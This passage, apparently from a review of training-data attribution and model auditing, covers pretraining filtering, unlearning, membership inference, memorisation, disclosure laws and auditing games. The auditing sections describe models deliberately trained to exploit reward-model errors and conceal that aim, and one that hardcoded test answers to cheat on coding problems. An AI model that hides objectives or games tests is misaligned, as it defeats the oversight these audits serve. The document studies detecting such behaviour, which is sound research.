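The random mask shows that losing 40% of the tokens does not by itself explain the drop. But the top-scoring tokens tended to be the most surprising ones, and a model learns most from surprising tokens, so masking them removed more of what the model could learn. A fairer control would mask randomly chosen tokens that were equally surprising. The models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and each condition had only one training run.

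Few of the highest-scoring tokens were medical terms. In Llama, many, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", expressed unwarranted certainty. This fits Paulo and colleagues' observation that influential bad advice tended to be overconfident. In Qwen, the pattern largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for how rare the words were, so it is too early to conclude that models become misaligned by learning overconfidence.

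### Filtering pretraining data

Most of these methods are applied after a model has learned most of what it knows. Developers can also filter the pretraining data to keep dangerous knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A second version added a classifier to avoid discarding harmless documents in the final stage of training. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

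The usual multiple-choice test was unsuitable because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, when guessing should score 25%. On a stricter version without visible options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general abilities. Because the models differed only in their training data, the comparison is also an unusually large retraining test, and it confirms that the knowledge came from the removed text.

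Filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant passage, the models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects, prevented this. No combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

Filtering can also work on individual tokens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and either ignored the models' errors on medical tokens or replaced those tokens with a marker. The largest model trained with replaced tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed instead, the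 fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

After the same refusal training, the model trained with token replacement refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, and seldom refused others. This is surprising because a model that knows nothing about a subject might be expected to have trouble refusing questions about it. The model trained without medical documents did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

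This may not carry over to unwanted traits. Rathi and Radford cite earlier studies in which models that had seen fewer examples of toxic text were harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. They suggest that a model can recognise medicine as unfamiliar, but that toxic remarks are harder to recognise without examples because they use familiar words. Filtering also left their models poor at telling one medical field from another, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse questions about infectious disease but answer questions about neurology.

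How long filtering keeps a model ignorant of a subject depends on how much someone will spend to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the relevant biology, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences they tested could withstand. But in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that anyone with a suitable dataset and the skill to use it could reverse the filtering for less than $100 in computing.

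They found similar results in their own experiments, in which they trained models of protein sequences without viral proteins. In the largest model, with three billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins fell by 0.12, while predictions for other proteins hardly changed. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80. Filtering therefore does little to stop a capable attacker who can download the weights and find the missing data. It protects more when the developer keeps the weights private or the data is hard to obtain.

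### Unlearning after training

Filtering requires a new pretraining run, but unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model. One method, RMU, trains the model so that its activations on the unwanted subject match a random vector, while its activations on other text stay the same.

Fine-tuning often brings back knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning. The fine-tuning could not have taught them those answers, so the weights must still have contained them.

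Even training on unrelated data can restore unlearned knowledge. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) recovered almost all of the original performance this way. Rephrasing a question or giving five examples in the prompt sometimes raised accuracy more than tenfold, and unlearning also reduced the models' general abilities. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while models trained on filtered data still lacked the knowledge. In Rathi and Radford's tests on the largest models, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token replacement as to undo RMU. In their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) conclude that current evaluations cannot establish that removed knowledge will stay removed after later updates.

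Unlearning a set of documents takes far less compute than retraining a model without them, but investigators cannot substitute it for retraining if the weights still contain what the model learned from those documents. In that case, the model's behaviour does not show what it would have done had it never seen them.

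## What can be learned when the training data are not disclosed

Filtering, unlearning and retraining tests require the training data, which the developers of the strongest models keep secret. An outsider who suspects that a chatbot learned to flatter its users from posts on a certain forum cannot remove the posts and retrain the model. The outsider must first find out whether the posts were in the training data at all.

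### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding from a model's outputs whether a particular text was in its training data. Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so a text with an unusually low loss may be one of them. For a text of n tokens, the simplest test calculates

loss = −(1/n) × (sum of ln p over the tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If the loss is below a threshold, the test classifies the text as training data. Some texts are easy to predict even for a model that never saw them, so other tests try to correct for this. Zlib divides the loss by the text's size after ordinary file compression, and Min-K% averages only the least predictable tokens. These tests need token probabilities, which many commercial chatbots do not return.

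Early tests of whether a text was in a large language model's training data looked promising. Researchers often used web pages from before the model's training cut-off as training texts and newer pages as the comparison. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that such tests reached an AUC of about 0.8. The AUC is the probability that a test scores a random training text above a random text from outside the training data, so guessing would give 0.5.

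But comparison texts that are newer than the training texts also mention newer events. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, examined six datasets used in research on membership tests with a classifier that only counted words and never queried a language model. In all six, the training texts differed strongly from the comparison texts, so a membership test could have scored well by detecting only a text's date or subject.

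*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these differences. It used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and matched the two groups of texts on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. A word-counting classifier then had an AUC of 0.50, which is chance level. Two of the 18 membership tests tied for the highest average AUC, 0.68. One of them, Zlib, scored only 0.59 on pretraining text but 0.78 on data from the next stage of training, which included school mathematics problems that were much easier to detect. Deliberately mismatching the groups changed the AUC of some tests by as much as 0.42.

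*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons for such weak results. A model usually sees each pretraining text only once among a vast number of others, so the text may leave little trace. Texts from outside the training data also share many phrases with texts inside it, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

Hayes and colleagues tested whether a stronger method would help. They trained more than 4,000 models on random halves of a large text collection, as Ilyas and colleagues had done with images. For each text, they compared the loss of the model being tested with the losses of models that had trained on that text and models that had not. For models that trained once on a typical amount of text for their size, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. When a small model trained twice on half as much text, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74, which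 supports the first explanation. Few outsiders could use this method on a commercial model, because they would have to train many comparable models on similar data.

An AUC does not show how often an accusation would be wrong. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) tested whether scientific papers were in the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of the papers that were not in the training data, the method found 15.6% of those that were. If a publisher tested 1,000 papers, 100 of which were in the training data, the method would correctly flag about 16 and falsely flag 9, so more than a third of the accusations would be false.

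### Tests of whole datasets

A publisher may care more about whether a developer used its collection than about any one paper. Use of a whole collection is easier to detect because averaging scores across many documents reduces the noise. Suppose training raises a document's score by 0.3 standard deviations. For a single document, this gives an AUC of only 0.58. The average score of 100 such documents has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, so it would be three standard errors above the average for outside documents.

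When half the papers in a collection were training data, Niu and colleagues detected this about 75% of the time with 30 papers and almost always with 100. However, they could identify fewer than 10% of the training papers individually while keeping wrongly identified papers to a tenth of the list. Their method also needs similar documents that were definitely not in the training data, and a few documents already known to be either in or out of it.

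A test of whether a model was trained on a particular dataset can fail if the comparison data are poorly matched. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three methods on 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases. The most successful method compares the suspect dataset with unseen data of the same kind. It was right in 28 of 32 cases when such data were available, but gave false positives when the two sets differed in style or difficulty. The second method, from *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), uses a language model to generate the comparison texts. It was right in only 12 of the 32 cases, apparently because 2,000 documents were too few to train a good generator. The third method checks whether showing the model another example from the dataset makes its predictions worse, which may suggest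 that it was trained on the dataset. This method flagged both the data used in training and the data held back.

Synthetic comparisons have worked better for images. In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) estimated what share of a set of images a developer had used to train a model. They made altered copies of the images with a different type of generator and compared the model's responses to the originals and the copies. The average error was below 10 percentage points for most of the five models they tested.

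Data owners who plan ahead can avoid the matching problem. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), the owner makes several watermarked rewordings of each document, publishes one and keeps the others private. If a model later predicts the public versions better than the private ones, differences in subject or date cannot be the reason. The method produced no false alarms on existing models that had not seen the data, but it does not work for anything published before its owner took this precaution.

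### Memorised passages

If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, that is much stronger evidence that it trained on the passage than a low loss is. But a model can also reproduce a short passage it never trained on. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data and 1.84% of comparable passages from outside it, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability.

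*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples of predictable text, such as a numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office. Cooper and colleagues reply that reproduction can still be evidence, but that such examples show the need for a proper comparison. They set the threshold for each claim by measuring the probability the model assigns to similar text that cannot have been in its training data.

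Memorisation varies widely between books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues estimated in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages in a large collection of pirated books. But 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book was in passages that the model would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts, compared with 0.4% of the novel *Sandman Slim*. In a book published after the model's training, only the copyright notice and popular quotations passed the researchers' threshold.

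Commercial chatbots have filters to stop them from reproducing copyrighted text, but these don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered between 4.0% and 95.8% of one *Harry Potter* book from each of four chatbots. The settings differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. Most attempts with other books recovered 10% or less.

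A model's failure to reproduce a text is weak evidence that the text was absent from its training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. When a model does reproduce a text, this does not show which copy it learned from. Microsoft's Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could complete several passages from one such book. Those passages were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible, that also appear all over the internet.

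### The language mix in a tokenizer

Developers often publish a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, even when they keep the training data secret. Most tokenizers start from single characters and repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbouring pair in a body of text. The order of the merges therefore shows which pairs were more common. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this order to estimate the shares of different languages and kinds of text in that body of text.

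Suppose the text contains only English and French. Out of every 1,000 pairs of letters, "th" accounts for 30 in English and 1 in French, and "ou" for 10 in English and 20 in French. If the tokenizer merged "ou" before "th", the English share e must satisfy

10e + 20(1 − e) ≥ 30e + 1(1 − e)

so English made up at most 49% of the text. Each further merge adds another inequality, and thousands of them together leave only a narrow range of possible mixtures. These estimates cover broad categories, and *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) calls them coarse for that reason.

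Unusual tokens can point to a particular source of training text. OpenAI's tokenizers include "davidjl", part of a Reddit user's name, as Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) note in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*. To test whether a tokenizer had been trained on a given dataset, they trained their own tokenizers with and without it, then checked which vocabularies were more like the target tokenizer's. This distinguished datasets used to train the tokenizer from others with an AUC of 0.77. But a model may not be trained on the same text as its tokenizer. GPT-3, for example, reused GPT-2's tokenizer. A tokenizer also gives no information about the example answers, preference pairs or rewards that developers use later.

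### Ranking candidate sources

An investigator with a collection of suspect documents can look for the one that best supports a given answer. OLMoTrace does this by exact matching, which fails when the model paraphrases. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) created a harder test in *DataDignity*, using 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles. They trained nine language models on the articles and asked questions, each answered by one article. The collection included decoys that closely resembled the real source but lacked the relevant fact.

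Li and colleagues trained a ranking program on answers whose source they knew. For new articles, it put the true source among its top ten in 52.2% of cases, compared with 37.3% for the best of eleven standard search methods. The figures were 77.2% and 55.7% for plainly worded questions, but only 17.7% and 12.0% for indirect ones. The models in these tests were known to have trained on every candidate document. When the dataset is secret, the investigator's collection may not include the true source, and the program would still return ten documents. The researchers also warn that a high rank does not definitively show that a document caused an answer.

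### Presence and cause

Even if a test proved that the flattering forum posts were in the chatbot's training data, showing that they caused the flattery would require an estimate of how the model would behave without them. None of these methods provides one. When the data are open, removing the examples most likely to be responsible may still change nothing, as Blank and colleagues found with OLMo 3.

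A text can also affect a model even if these tests do not detect it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could tell that a text was in the training data and how easily they could extract it, so a text that ranks high on one measure of memory may rank low on the other. Neither measures a text's effect on behaviour. A text that was not in the training data cannot have influenced the model directly, but with error rates this high, a negative result does not establish that the text was absent.

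### Disclosure laws

Recent laws give outsiders some of the missing information. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. In the Commission's template for the summary, developers must name large public datasets, list the top tenth of scraped web domains by amount of content, and give broad size ranges for each type of data. The summary covers post-training as well as pretraining, and must identify any publicly available models used to generate synthetic data.

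With such a summary, an outsider could train small models with and without a named public dataset to test whether the dataset produces the behaviour in question. Information about synthetic data may be more useful, because a model can pick up habits such as sycophancy from the models that wrote its preference data. If the summary names one of those models, an outsider could fine-tune an open model on its answers and test for the same habit. A positive result would show that the proposed cause is plausible, but not that it operated in the original model. The summary does not reveal the individual documents, their exact proportions or the order of training, so nobody could repeat the original run from it.

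California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released since 2022. Developers must post a high-level description of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic text. The collection dates would help researchers choose comparison texts for membership tests. The descriptions are less useful than the EU summaries for causal questions, because a developer can meet most of the requirements in general terms. At best, researchers can use them to choose which kinds of data to try when training a small model.

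xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the Californian law in December 2025. It argued that the law takes trade secrets without compensation, compels speech and is too vague. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described the secrets at risk only in general terms.

Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern risks to society, such as harm to elections or public health. Examples in the rules include records of what individual users saw, data behind recommendations, and the results of platforms' own randomised tests. A platform may ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets,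 but it must propose an alternative. A separate provision covers public data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

Of the three laws, this one offers the best evidence about causes. If a platform has randomly given some users a new ranking formula, its results could show how the formula changed what they saw and did. Researchers could also check whether hostile posts rise because of predicted engagement or because the algorithm favours politics in general, which Piccardi and colleagues could not determine from outside X. But the law gives access only to existing data and does not let researchers order new experiments, so they would have no results to request if a platform had never tried, for example, ranking posts by users' later satisfaction.

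### The right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision with serious effects on them is fully automated. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, after a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk.

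The Court held that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually used to turn the person's data into the result, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation closely resembles the counterfactual explanations of Wachter and colleagues and has the same limits. An applicant might learn that a higher income would have reversed the refusal, but not whether the developer chose a poor target or trained the model on biased records.

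A company cannot refuse an explanation simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that always put trade secrets first, such as a general rule in Austrian law.

### Arguments for and against disclosure

Developers also argue that training data is expensive to collect, clean and mix, and that a competitor who saw the result could copy it for much less. This argument is stronger for the exact mixture and the filtering methods than for a list of sources, although a published tokenizer already reveals part of the mixture.

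Privacy and security are better reasons not to publish the data itself. Web text contains personal details, and a public copy would preserve them after their owners had deleted the originals. A detailed list of sources could also show attackers where to plant harmful text for the next model. But neither reason justifies refusing access to an investigator who works on the developer's premises and takes away only results.

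Copyright gives developers another motive for secrecy, because a full list of the works used in training would make it easier for authors to sue. American AI companies argue that training on copyrighted work is fair use. Two American judgments have largely accepted this, with limits, but a German court found that memorised lyrics in a model can infringe copyright, as Ahmed and colleagues report. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that creators cannot exercise their rights while they do not know who used their work. A company's fear of lawsuits is a poor reason for the law to let it keep the list secret.

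Fully open models such as OLMo show that training data can be disclosed, though OLMo's developer is a non-profit institute with no lead over competitors to protect. Much of the best evidence about how training data shapes language models comes from OLMo, because anyone can alter its data and retrain it. But a cause found in OLMo may not explain the same behaviour in a commercial chatbot.

Supervised access could let researchers study the commercial systems themselves, and there is a precedent in hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) uses candidates' scores and demographic data from pymetrics, a company that sells hiring software. Under the agreement, the company had 30 days to review each publication and could ask only for the removal of confidential information. The agreement did not cover the models' training data, so the researchers could study outcomes but not what in the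 data produced them.

To test causes, an agreement would also have to let investigators request retraining. The developer could run the altered training on its own machines and return only the measurements, which would keep the data and weights private. Investigators would need a way to verify that the developer had run the requested test. Full retraining is expensive, so requests would usually be limited to fine-tuning, but many of the behaviors that worry users may come from that stage.

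## Checking whether an explanation is correct

Investigators who can't retrain a model often have little to go on except whether an explanation looks plausible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that plausibility can mislead. A saliency map is a picture marking the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. If the map for a photograph of a bird highlights the bird, most people will conclude that the classifier recognised it from those pixels.

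Adebayo and colleagues replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the map as they went. A network with random weights cannot recognise birds, so the map should change. Maps from the plain gradient and from a method called GradCAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM looked the same throughout.

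In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a classifier or training data. The maps look convincing because outlines usually follow the object in the picture.

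Some methods failed the test only when the maps were compared by eye. One such method multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. If black pixels have the value 0, they score 0 whatever the weights are, so the map of a white digit on a black background always shows the digit. Randomising the weights scrambled which pixels counted for or against the answer, and the correlation with the original map fell to about zero, but a viewer would still have seen the digit.

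### What a randomisation check can rule out

Researchers soon treated these checks as a minimum standard. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied them to programs that locate objects in images, and the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists them among the standard ways to evaluate an explanation method. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls passing them a necessary condition.

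Checking that an explanation changes when the model's weights change is far from sufficient to show that the explanation is correct. A program that used the weights to seed random noise would pass this test. The plain gradient passed too, but when Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attributions predicted a network's response to small changes, no method clearly beat chance on images.

Methods that trace outputs to training data can also be checked by comparing their results for a trained network and a random one. BM25, a word-search method, ranks passages without using the model, so its ranking would be the same for both. That ranking alone is therefore not evidence of what a particular model learned from.

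### Auditing games

A stricter test is to check an explanation method against a known right answer. Researchers deliberately train a behaviour into a model, then check whether the method finds it. For example, Bhalla and colleagues added a goblin habit to preference data. In an auditing game, the investigators do not know what the researchers have planted.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning, even when those scores were mistaken. They first trained it on invented documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors that appeared only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general aim instead of a list of habits. Further training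 taught it to conceal the aim.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four teams then investigated the model and three found the objective. The successful teams could study the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only query it. This suggests that access matters, but the fourth team lacked both weights and data, so the game can't show which mattered more. The fourth team's failure might also reflect its skill or luck, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer.

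An automated investigator can replay the game as often as needed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one built from a language model that could chat with the suspect model, inspect its activations and search its training data by meaning. In one run, the investigator noticed that the suspect model recommended bottled water too often and followed this up. It won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and often stuck to its first idea. When the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. If ten independent runs each had a 13% chance of winning, at least one would succeed 75% of the time, but the investigator would still have to recognise the right answer among the ten.

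Bricken and colleagues found that searching the training data and using tools to read activations were key to winning the game. This is better evidence about the effect of access than the human game, because they could compare many runs. But they had used this game to develop the investigator, so its success rate may be lower on other models.

### AuditBench

Results from a single planted objective may not apply to others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, producing 56 models in total.

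The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous rule.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
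| Many answers whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations run by another program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools, none of which read activations, worked because a second language model wrote a wide variety of inputs. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

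How the researchers trained a model mattered as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, models that had learned from conversations and were then trained with an explicit penalty for confessing. On that group, the investigator did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with chat alone.

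A tool can find relevant evidence without leading the investigator to the right explanation. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have, which misled the investigator.

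None of the tools searched the training data, so these results do not show how much searching it would have helped. The investigator also only had to name the behaviour. Explaining it would still require finding the training examples that produced it.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An investigator with an earlier version of the model can look for what fine-tuning changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, describe a method called the Activation Difference Lens. They ran both versions on 10,000 random web texts and calculated, for each of the first five tokens,

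difference at position j = average of [activation after fine-tuning − activation before]

The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, so a large average difference means the model's activations have shifted in the same direction whatever the input. The researchers interpreted this shift by identifying the tokens it made more likely, and by adding an enlarged copy of it to the model's activations as the model answered ordinary requests.

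One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, an effect called subliminal learning. The ten tokens that the shift made most likely included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to write about cat coffee.

In a test of the lens, GPT-5 investigated 33 models with planted facts or habits. With the lens and five questions to the models, it identified the broad objective for 91% of them. Without the lens, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. It got the details right less often, scoring at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the models with the lens and 1% without it.

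The lens works because every fine-tuning example concerns the same subject, so the model can reduce its prediction error by always favouring that subject. Minder and colleagues tested this by restoring activations to their values before fine-tuning, but only along the direction in which fine-tuning had shifted them. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests overfitting.

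### Whether planted causes are too easy to find

Overfitting of this kind would be less likely in a commercial chatbot, because its developer trains it on many subjects at once. When Minder and colleagues added one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents, the traces became much weaker. When they added as many unrelated documents as fine-tuning documents, the investigator on average could no longer name even the broad subject. In some models, the mixing also weakened the planted belief, so the investigator may have failed partly because there was less to find. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

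Planted behaviours can also show up in ordinary text. Researchers gave 76 models with planted behaviours the first three tokens of random texts to continue. They then ranked the continuations by how much more predictable each was to the fine-tuned model than to another model. The highest-ranked continuations often revealed the behaviour, even in models meant to show it only after a secret trigger. With these continuations, an investigator solved 73% of AuditBench cases. A model that was strategically hiding an objective would probably not reveal it this way, so a high score on models that do reveal their behaviours may be weak evidence that the method would work on one that hides them.

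In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters for "model organisms", which are models with planted behaviours. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in two base models, each with about a billion parameters. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

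The most realistic method added examples of the quirk to the preference data that OLMo 2's developers had used, then repeated that stage of training. The other methods fine-tuned a finished model, as most earlier studies had done. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also trained more models on the first models' answers, using a different base model each time to avoid subliminal learning.

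One way they looked for the quirks was with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Correct identifications with the oracle |
|---|---|
| Average over the directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Examples added to the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Training on another model's answers | 16.3% |

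More realistic training made the quirks much harder to find, but not because the models showed the quirks more weakly. The reason may be that the usual fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that the oracle can detect. A model trained on another model's ordinary-looking answers picks up the quirk without the style.

Adding unrelated data did not reliably have the same effect. In eight comparisons using the oracle, it made quirks harder to find in two, made them easier to find in two, and made little difference in four. This conflicts with what Minder and colleagues found, though the two studies used different quirks and mostly different tools. The ranking of training methods also changed from one quirk to another, so no single correction can convert a success rate on planted quirks into a rate for natural behaviour.

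The models were small, and even the realistic method planted the quirk deliberately at one stage of training. The best results also generally required comparing the model with an earlier version, which outsiders seldom have. I would treat a tool's score on planted behaviours as an optimistic estimate until the tool has worked on models trained in several different ways.

### Whether explanations help people

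A useful explanation should also help people predict what the model will do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. In a second phase, participants also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. This gain of about 15 correct predictions out of 700 may be due to chance.

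The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the second question. They sometimes misled people who had been right without them. One explanation compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant drew the wrong conclusion about how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

Studies with people are slow, so researchers often use language models as the predictors instead. Hong and Roth also tried this and found that explanations raised the accuracy of a stronger model by about 15 percentage points and of a weaker one by about 30, far more than they raised people's accuracy. The language model's predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can predict correctly without using the explanation, in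 which case its accuracy is not evidence that the explanation is good.

Fluent wording does not seem to help much. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which used a language model as the predictor, inserting the most important sentence into a fixed template helped considerably. Rewriting the most important evidence as smooth prose gave only very small gains.

People may also need an explanation to notice a model's errors. In the flat-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing the model's workings made errors harder to notice. Spurious cues, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray that a model uses in place of the disease, can be even harder to find. In a later study, *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to depend on artificial cues. The explanations, which included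 rankings of training images, did not reliably reveal cues that users did not already suspect, especially faint ones such as a blurred background. Some explanations also pointed to cues that the model did not use.

### Five claims that need different evidence

Many of these disputes arise because people use evidence for one claim to support another. Matlin and colleagues distinguish five claims about training data.

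| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Certain data contributed to a behaviour | An influence estimate for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | Whether the same data would be useful in later training |
| A property of the data explains its contribution | Inspection of the data and comparison with rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on that property |
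| The relationship predicts new cases | Predictions tested on cases that played no part in producing them | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
| Changing the data helps | An experiment that isolates the change and measures its side effects | Whether the reason for trying it was right, and whether it would work elsewhere |
| The data shaped the model's inner workings in a certain way | A separately tested account linking data, activations and behaviour | Which data to use next |

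The investigation of OLMo 2's harmful answers shows that evidence for one of these claims may not support another. Xiao and Aranguri's ranking of preference pairs supported the first claim. They made a claim of the second kind when they suggested that GPT-4o had given harmful answers higher scores for following instructions. Swapping the labels of the highest-ranked pairs greatly reduced harmful answers, which is good evidence for the fourth claim. But the swap would have worked whatever had caused the bad labels, so it did not confirm the suggestion about GPT-4o. They could have tested that suggestion by having GPT-4o grade the same answers again without the instruction-following criteria and checking whether its preferences changed.

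Adding the behaviour vector to the earlier model made it comply with harmful requests. This linked activations to behaviour, but it did not show how the preference data had produced those activations, which the fifth claim requires. Matlin and colleagues cite an experiment that came closer. Changing the pretraining data changed when certain attention heads (components that move information between tokens) appeared in a model, and the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt changed at the same time.

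Investigators can establish the claims in any order. A developer can repair a model without understanding its inner workings, and a correct account of those workings may not suggest a repair. If a repair fails, either the explanation or the influence estimate behind it could be wrong. Matlin and colleagues recommend retraining small models to check the estimate before abandoning the explanation.

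They also recommend reporting the sign and size of each estimated effect as well as its rank. The linear datamodeling score measures only whether the estimates put the results in the right order. Suppose an investigator estimates that three documents improve a model by 3, 2 and 1 points, but the documents actually change it by −1, −2 and −3. The rank correlation is perfect, yet a developer who added more text like the first document would make the model worse.
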